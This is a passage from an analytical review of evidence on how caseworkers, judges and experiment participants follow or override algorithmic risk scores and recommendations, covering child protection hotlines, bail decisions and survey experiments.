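In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 participants, most of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school pupils had scored in a national mathematics test. Each of 20 profiles listed nine facts about a real pupil, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were typically off by 15 to 20. The recommendation became the final answer for 108 participants. The other 184 saw it already filled in and could change it. Everyone could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction.

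Participants who could change a recommendation did so 63% of the time, so they were not rubber-stamping. Yet their final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those who could not make changes. They also made fewer and smaller changes to the worst recommendations, where changes would have helped most. They changed recommendations in the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the rest. When they did change one of the worst, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the rest.

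Sele and Chugunova's conclusion that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake" comes from an experiment in which the monitors had no way to spot the model's large errors. The model made these errors when a pupil did much better or worse than pupils with the same profile usually do, and the monitors had only the nine facts that the model had already used. Brandt's officer, by contrast, had payslips that the software had not taken into account. An agency that shows its officials only the data fields behind the recommendation puts them in the same position as the Zurich students, and it should not expect their changes to improve the recommendations much.

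Participants changed the model's recommendations as often as the other person's, but their changes to the model's were about 0.9 percentiles smaller. Sele and Chugunova regard this as automation bias. That label is doubtful because changes made the predictions worse on average, so leaving the advice alone was not undue deference. The evidence on people's willingness to use the model is firmer. Participants chose it 66% of the time when they could not change its recommendation, and the share rose by seven percentage points when they could. Letting people change recommendations can therefore make an algorithm more acceptable while making the decisions slightly worse.

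Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave participants evidence that they could check against the advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They answered, saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

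In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates leave out cases in which a participant's first answer was already wrong and agreed with the wrong advice, so that the participant missed the AI's error without switching.

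Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure probably does not measure aversion, because it counts every trial in which the AI was right and the participant kept their first answer. The number of trials analyzed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the 45% includes many people who had already given the right answer and agreed with the AI.

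The researchers tentatively credit the cadets' better results to military education and training in AI. But the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they identified 77% correctly, whereas the public managed 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, choice of career and the year of the survey, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

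Neither group responded significantly differently to the AI than to the human analyst, which agrees with the Dutch citizen surveys. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way. The young members of the public made no such distinction.

All of these participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them more willing to resist it. Officials usually see the recommendation first, and *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes experiments on whether changing that order helps.

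### Advice that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system they knew was discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

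Of the participants, 460 decided alone. Another 477 had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The remaining 474 had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. As with the Dutch comparison, equal rates do not show whether people followed the advice often or rarely. The Commission's two summaries are both accurate but emphasise different parts of the result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and EU Policy Lab (2025) that they were "just as likely to follow" it whether or not the system was fair. Participants chose the applicant the AI favoured only about 55% of the time, even when it graded that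 applicant two grades above the other. Most would have earned more by always following either system.

This weak influence still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. Even if each recommendation has only a small effect, the effects all go in the same direction, so frequent overrides do not protect applicants from a biased system if the overrides have little to do with the bias.

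Before the task, participants in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues stated which kinds of applicant they favoured. These preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The preferences and the AI's recommendations therefore seem to have influenced choices separately, which is less consistent with selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude instead that participants overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants they preferred and followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched their preferences.

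A hiring experiment at the University of Washington suggests that biased advice has more influence when nothing in the file contradicts it. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally well qualified. The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions and varied how strongly they favoured candidates of one race. Participants' choices reflected the bias, as the title of HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* indicates. They could follow the biased suggestions without rejecting a better candidate, whereas the Dutch participants would have had to dismiss a teacher with a good or mixed evaluation and keep one with a bad evaluation. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that people resist advice mainly when they can see a reason to.

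### Scores on real applications

The other experiments used invented decisions, but officers in the American admissions experiment described earlier were choosing real students. Lee and colleagues estimated that, for the 14,305 applicants about whom the two models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

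Their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out heavy reliance on the score, but not a smaller influence that would matter to a rejected applicant.

The officers may have given the score almost no weight, or they may have taken it seriously but ignored small differences, since the two models' scores differed on average by only about one and a half points on a ten-point scale. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which. They take the steady rise in admission rates with the displayed score as a sign that the scores mattered. But the same pattern would appear even if no officer had looked at a score, because the models predicted admission from much of the same file that the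 officers read.

### What vignettes leave out

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of a case that participants judge once. Officials' daily work differs from this in ways that probably affect how much they defer to an algorithm's recommendations.

One difference between these experiments and officials' daily work is caseload. The Dutch participants made a single decision with no time limit. In the citizen surveys, the researchers also excluded everyone who finished in under three minutes or failed an attention check. This is sensible in survey research, but it removes the people who most resemble an official rushing through her files. The West Point cadets did work under time pressure, but only for ten aircraft.

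Participants in a survey have no supervisor either. Nobody asked the Dutch participants to justify departures from the score or counted how many they made. In the model of blame set out earlier, the extra blame for a failed override, d, is zero for them, so a vignette cannot detect deference that comes from fear of blame. Interviews from the Joint Research Centre's study suggest that employers strongly influence decisions. The 13 professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

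Survey experiments are too short for participants to form habits of deference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect deference to grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, supports this expectation. It found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. About half the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong, so participants had much more reason to expect a mistake than an official whose software has been right in the last 200 files.

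The experiments also lack real consequences. The Zurich students earned an average bonus of about six francs, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks. Higher stakes could change behaviour in either direction. An officer who knows that a family may lose its rent money might read the file more carefully than a survey participant would. She might also follow the software more closely, because she would have to answer for an override that turned out badly.

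## Field studies of child protection screening

When workers on an American child protection hotline make a mistake, an abused child may suffer further injury, or a family may go through a needless and frightening investigation. Many agencies have considered giving these workers a risk score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union in which 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child protection. In one county, a technical fault created something close to an experiment.

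### How the Allegheny hotline works

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker records the allegation and can look up the family in the county's administrative data, which contain hundreds of items, such as earlier reports, criminal records and use of public welfare. Workers find it hard to use these data systematically. The tool condenses this information into a risk score from 1 to 20. One statistical model predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case.

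The worker then "screens in" the referral, which starts an investigation, or "screens it out". She is free to do either for most scores, but if any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool displays a "mandatory screen-in" flag and she needs a supervisor's approval to screen the referral out. Despite its name, the flag is only a recommendation to investigate, and screening out a flagged referral is an override. A score without a flag is not a clear recommendation either way, so researchers look instead at how often workers investigate at each level of the scale.

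The law requires an investigation for some calls, such as those in which the caller alleges bodily injury or sexual abuse, so the studies of workers' discretion leave these calls out.

### The wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some of the tool's database queries had returned zero when the family's record held something else, so the tool had calculated many scores from incomplete histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that workers saw up to December 2017 with scores recalculated from the full records. A longer version of the paper, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, counts 10,946 referrals from this period. The displayed score was correct in about 22% of them, too low in 53% and too high in 24%. The errors were usually small.

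Researchers can use wrong scores to tell whether a worker judges cases herself or merely follows the score, because a worker who agrees with a correct score could be doing either. Suppose two families both receive a score of 12, but the second should have received an 18 because the software missed several earlier investigations. A worker who relies on the score will treat the two families alike, while one who reads the records will find the earlier investigations and be more likely to investigate the second family.

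De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Allegheny's workers treated families differently when the displayed score was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The results suggest that they had good reason, since the county went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases with too low a score, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. Workers were less discerning about scores that were too high. They investigated these cases noticeably less often than others with the same displayed score at the very top of the scale, but not elsewhere.

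Workers investigated 66% of all cases flagged at the top of the scale and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken flags, although each override needed a supervisor's approval. The 43% doesn't measure how often workers detected errors, because a mistaken flag means only that the placement score should have been below 18, and a family with a score of 17 may well need an investigation.

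The two percentages show that workers could tell mistaken flags from correct ones to some extent, but only a comparison with similar unflagged families can show whether a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely. Fogliato and colleagues made that comparison and found that a mistaken flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. Investigations of these families also seemed less likely to lead to services. The researchers see a slight tendency towards automation bias, but there were only 41 such referrals, and the result (p = 0.02) missed their 1% threshold for statistical significance.

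The pattern may also have come from the approval rule rather than from automation bias. Workers had to ask a supervisor before screening out a flagged referral, but they could investigate one without asking anyone. A worker who saw the contrary evidence and put no special trust in the flag might still have investigated, either to avoid having to ask or to avoid blame if the child later came to harm.

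The fault was not random, which limits what researchers can conclude from it. Among families with the same correct score, workers were more likely to investigate those whose displayed score was too low. The lower displayed score can hardly have caused this, so these families probably differed in other ways that worried the workers. Fogliato and colleagues argue that their comparison of decisions can show that workers did not follow scores blindly, but cannot by itself prove automation bias.

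Workers may not have noticed the fault, since the researchers suggest they might have detected it if the screen had displayed the facts behind each score. A worker can protect a child from a wrong score without recognising the error, by basing the decision on other evidence.

The workers also took the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 77% of the referrals whose correct score called for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. Because of the fault, the flag did not appear on more than two-thirds of the referrals that should have had one, yet workers investigated these just as often as those with a visible flag. Most of the referrals with a missing flag still had a fairly high score on the screen. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general, in which case it affected decisions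 even where the score was wrong.

### Overrides and racial disparity

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked whether workers' decisions in Allegheny County led to a larger or smaller disparity between Black and white children than the tool alone would have. Soon after they reported their results in 2022, the county told them that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with the county's data and exclusions in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the share of children screened in, leaving out cases in which workers had no choice.

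| Data and decision-maker | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Original data, workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Original data, tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| County's data, workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| County's data, workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
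| County's data, tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held after the change of data. The tool alone would have produced a gap more than twice as large as the one in the workers' decisions. But in the county's data, the workers' gap was almost the same before the tool was introduced. The workers therefore reduced disparity only relative to a hypothetical system in which nobody could overrule the tool, and they did so by continuing to decide much as they had before.

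Part of the contrast also arises because the comparison did not hold the number of investigations constant. The tool-alone percentages match the shares of children whom the tool labelled high risk, so on the county's data the hypothetical system would investigate about 59% of Black and white children combined, while the workers investigated about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues held the number of investigations constant and found a smaller contrast. The tool alone would have screened in 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the rest, a gap of 15 points, while workers using it screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of nine. They found no sign that workers followed the tool more readily for one group than for the other, and attributed the workers' smaller gap to the other information they used in all their decisions.

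*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* summarises the Allegheny finding as workers overriding "erroneous decisions", which goes further than the data allow. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. On the county's data, the workers did better, with 50.4% against the tool's 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate. They also doubt the measure, because a decision to investigate can affect the outcomes the tool is meant to predict, and workers do not regard those outcomes as the aim of screening. A narrower gap may well be fairer, but these figures cannot show that workers spared the right families an investigation.

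Findings also differ on whether the tool changed racial disparities. A study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, as described in Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), found that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in screening decisions, case openings and removals from home. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant effect on the gap in screening. Two members of the Rittenhouse team, including Rhema Vaithianathan, helped to develop the tool, which makes independent confirmation more valuable but does not make their result wrong.

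### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare workers' decisions with scores but provide little evidence on whether children are safer when workers can consult a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new referrals. After someone read the allegation aloud, one member looked up the family's score, which ranked the children from 1 to 20 by their predicted risk of removal from home within two years. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a decision.

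Grimon and Mills randomised 4,681 children by household. The software displayed a score for some families and withheld it for the others, and a family that was reported again stayed in the same group. The teams were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records. They built an index of harm from six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or drug exposure. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see a score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower for these children, at about 13 per 100 children compared with about 17 (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower (p = 0.004).

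These results are encouraging but fragile. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the method for combining them or the test on the worst 1%. All six outcomes improved, but none significantly at the 5% level on its own, and a simple count of separate harm-related visits gives p = 0.10. Vaithianathan, whose centre built the tool, also helps to lead the research programme that includes the trial.

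Teams with a score did not investigate more families overall or shift their investigations towards families with high scores. At each score level, the chance of an investigation was almost the same with or without the tool, so if the scores helped, it was not because the teams followed them. Teams with a score still seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate. The children they screened out later suffered less harm, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team had no score.

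Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, teams did not have to piece together a family's history and could focus more on what had changed. The discussion notes give this some support, as teams with a score were slightly more likely to mention siblings or custody and to use words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty.

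An auditor who checked only how often decisions matched scores would probably conclude that these teams ignored the tool. The trial suggests that officials can use a recommendation and still reach their own decision. It does not show whether they would have resisted a wrong score, because the researchers did not plant any.

The evidence that workers with the score also did better than the score alone is weaker. The law ruled out a group in which the tool made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, the rule did slightly worse than the workers for realistic benefits of an investigation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate later suffered much more harm than average when the team had no score,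 but only slightly more when it had one (p = 0.07 for the difference). If this difference is real, requiring teams with the score to investigate every such child would have added little benefit.

Among children with below-average predicted risk, the trial's teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children when they had no score. When they had a score, they investigated both groups at similar rates. These findings should be treated with particular caution because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the tool reduced differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others. Earlier drafts reported these reductions as highly significant because of an error in the use of a statistics package, but the corrected estimates are not statistically distinguishable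 from zero.

### How caseworkers talk about the scores

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (*Sociological Science*, 2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The county used a similar tool from the same developers. The teams discussed 207 referrals, spending an average of 12 minutes on each, and could see a score for only some of the referrals. Unlike the teams in the randomised trial, they looked up the score only after discussing the case and reaching a first assessment.

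The workers paid most attention to very high and very low scores and found those in between of little use. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score the agency would be expected to remove from home. These percentages could have helped workers interpret a 12, but nobody discussed them.

When the score matched the team's first assessment, workers took it as confirmation and moved on, and the researchers saw nobody question it. When the score did not match, workers looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to the past or to a single factor such as a parent's drinking, or that it had too little information about the family's situation. One team defended a decision to screen out a referral with a score of 19 by pointing out that the problems were old and that the agency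 had already investigated them.

High scores changed only two decisions, both towards investigating. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider the case of a child with cuts of uncertain origin. The other case involved alleged sexual abuse. The team had planned to screen out the referral because the child already had an open one. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said she was uncomfortable screening it out, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral.

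Explaining away a score can be reasonable, since the tool did not include the current allegation and the county had told workers so in training. But workers questioned only the scores they disagreed with, so a team was unlikely to correct a mistaken first impression. Some of their reasoning was also wrong. For example, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this tool did not use criminal records. The transcripts are evidence that workers used their own judgement, but weaker evidence that they used it well, because there is no independent check on which decisions were right.

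Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, which they take as further evidence that scores rarely changed workers' minds. The randomised trial makes this evidence less certain, because its teams' decisions were also almost unrelated to the scores, yet apparently improved. Scores may have had more influence in the trial because teams saw them before deliberating, when the scores could still direct their attention, whereas the Douglas County teams had already formed a view. The West Point cadets, who also answered before seeing any advice, were similarly slow to switch. This explanation is a guess, because the two counties differed in other ways and the Douglas County workers knew that researchers were recording them.

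### What made independent judgement possible

In all three counties, workers had information that the score lacked. The Allegheny workers heard the caller's account and could open the records behind the score. The tools in the two Colorado counties left out the current allegation, which is often decisive under the law, so workers could not do the job properly by copying the score. In the trial county, for instance, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history with the agency. They should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

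Extra information is probably not enough on its own, since Hanna Brandt's officer did not open the payslips. But hotline workers take in the allegation as part of the job, and in the Colorado trial someone read it aloud before anyone looked up the score. The tools there also gave a number, so the teams still had to decide what to do, whereas Brandt's officer could approve a finished decision.

Prior practice may also have mattered. Many Allegheny workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. Their data end less than a year and a half after the launch, and child protection agencies have high staff turnover, so workers with that background have probably become much rarer. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, which examines another aspect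 of hotline work, reports that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to investigate when the risk score was the same. Experience evidently affects decisions separately from the score, but the higher investigation rate does not show that senior workers judged better.

The evidence for training is weaker. Managers in the trial county used examples to teach workers not to decide by the score alone, and those teams seem to have used the score well. Douglas County gave its workers three hours of compulsory training, but some admitted not reading the materials, and some did not know which records the tool used. The county's workers did not defer to the scores either. Training may therefore help people understand a score, but it may not be the reason they don't defer to it.

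Having time and colleagues could also have helped. Twelve minutes, though short for a decision about a child's safety, is enough to read a file and disagree about it, and a team that must reach agreement gives each member a chance to object. None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so they cannot show which mattered most.

It is also unclear how workers' use of a score changes over the years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect workers to defer more as they gain experience with a reliable system. Haim and Vaithianathan found the opposite in a large county in the western United States, where a technical restriction let only morning teams see the score. Access to it slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, but the effect faded over time. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although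 the average risk score was the same. The researchers could not properly check whether the teams had already differed before the tool arrived, because they could not identify which earlier referrals belonged to morning teams.

A wider study, *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024), also found a modest effect. In data from 121 counties in eight states, adopting risk tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%. An average this small could mean that workers generally use their own judgement, but it could equally mean that they ignore the tools, or that they follow them in some counties and resist them in others.

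The hotline findings should apply best to offices where officials learn something important about the person before deciding that is not in the software's data. They are a poor guide to offices where officials see only the data behind the recommendation, as the Zurich students did, or have too little time to look further.

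## Field studies of bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts, the judge receives a risk score and a recommendation before deciding, and can depart from both. Bail is therefore a discretion point, even though the official is a judge and not a caseworker. It is easier to study than most discretion points because courts record which released defendants miss a hearing or face a new arrest, and in some places judges must by law consider little besides these two risks. Many courts also assign cases in rotation, so different judges receive similar defendants.

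### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judge received a report on each defendant that scored the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Judges generally decided from this report, then announced the decision over a video link in a hearing that usually took less than five minutes.

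The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. These figures partly reflect what defendants could afford, because the researchers counted defendants as released if they paid money bail and as detained if they did not. A judge who set the same bail for two people could therefore appear to follow the recommendation for one and override it for the other.

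A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant's risk, or because she accepts its view of the risk but wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did. Only a disagreement about risk tests her skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they compare those 80 with the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. Her discretion made the decisions less accurate if the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, is higher among the defendants she released than it would have been in the algorithm's group. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but releases a different share of them, has the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

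Court records give M directly but not A, because outcomes are missing for the people whom the algorithm would have released but the judges detained. The researchers estimated A from differences between judges. For each judge, they calculated what share of the defendants with scores below a given cutoff were released, and how many of those released went on to commit misconduct. They then drew a straight line through the 62 results and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below the cutoff had been released. This is reasonable because the rota gave the judges similar defendants, and because many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score.

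The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, and the estimated misconduct rate among them is 13.8%. A judge who releases the same share beats the algorithm only if her misconduct rate is below 13.8%. The researchers repeated the comparison at other cutoffs to cover stricter and more lenient judges.

The result depends heavily on extending that line. If the researchers had ignored the rota and assumed only that the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all badly, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of their method extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or the worst about the few remaining defendants. Under that version, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

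### Nine judges in ten

In the main analysis, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues also report the 90% figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

They also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the rate would have been an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. If both numbers are right, the detained defendants were on average less risky than those released.

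This second finding is much less certain. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true figure could easily be 16%, in which case the judges as a group chose no worse than chance. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The 90% has a standard error of six points, so there is little doubt that most judges did worse than the algorithm.

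Pretrial risk tools make many errors that a judge could correct, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city introduced more errors than they corrected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that measured the accuracy of six such tools by the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random defendant who later commits misconduct than to a random defendant who does not. The six tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, and a coin toss would score 0.5.

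### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode recommendations about as often as the others, which fits the earlier point that an override rate does not measure judgement. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who overrode recommendations more often hired worse employees.

Judges' skill relative to the algorithm persisted over time, which luck alone would not produce. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who was one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

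The researchers divided the 62 judges into two groups to find out what set the better ones apart. The "high-skill" group contains every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This generous definition probably includes some judges who did do worse, which blurs the contrasts between the groups. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested several characteristics on only 62 people, so one could easily stand out by chance.

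Both groups treated the facts behind the score, such as criminal history, in much the same way, but they differed over facts the algorithm ignored. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, both of which do predict misconduct. High-skill judges set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

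The hotline workers described earlier also had information that their score lacked, and it seems to have helped them. But the extra facts in the report led most of the judges in the bail study to make new mistakes, which suggests that such information helps only officials who know which parts of it matter.

Angelova and colleagues also studied how judges ruled after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while awaiting trial for something else. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually made the original decision to release. Yet over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. (The estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the groups falls just short of conventional significance if the estimates are independent.)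 The researchers' explanation, that a vivid recent case distorts judgement, fits better than fear of blame. The extra detentions were mostly of people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, so the judges were giving up whatever protection from blame the recommendation offered.

### Kentucky after 2011

The Kentucky studies describe tools and rules from the 2010s, but they cover a longer period. Kentucky has used risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and a 2011 law made them a mandatory part of every bail decision. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined the results in more than a million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

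Even these changes did not last. According to The Intercept's (2020) report on Stevenson's work, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that "judges were going back to their prior ways". If officials deferred more to a recommendation as it became familiar, the effect should have grown. Kentucky is not a clean test of this because the state adopted a new tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in 2013, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar decline in Virginia, where judges used a risk tool for sentencing.

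Albright found a much larger effect in the same state, where recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The two results are compatible because Stevenson looked at the whole caseload, and a recommendation may greatly affect defendants near the dividing line while hardly changing the total.

In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright also found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation of release for Black defendants with a moderate risk score than for white defendants with the same rating. Stevenson, quoted in Criminal Legal News, explains that judges read "moderate" as low risk when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was Black. That would be selective adherence, and more worrying than the small differences in the Dutch surveys because it involves experienced officials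 deciding real cases. But the gap can also arise if courts that see more Black defendants follow recommendations less often in general, even if no individual judge treats Black and white defendants differently. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare decisions by the same judge.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The most direct test of whether a score changes bail decisions is a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment in randomly selected cases and withheld it in the others. The assessment adds up points for nine factors and recommends how strict the bail conditions should be. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this was the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court.

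Judges who had the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, though they might have decided most of those cases the same way without it. The assessment made no significant difference to how often judges released people who went on to reoffend, or how often they were needlessly strict with people who did not. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The Dane County trial supports that, but it could have missed an effect as small as the gap of 2.4 percentage points between judges and the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city. About 30% of defendants had each of the main outcomes, so if the two groups were of equal size, a simple comparison between them would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

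In a later analysis of the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the assessment alone with judges who decided without it. The assessment's recommendations would have led to more errors about reoffending and more unnecessary cash bail. This is compatible with the result from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, including how strict they were. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. In a court with such a tool, the most useful overrides would correct its severity, and judges could make them without special knowledge of the defendant.

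### Whether frequent overrides are good judgement

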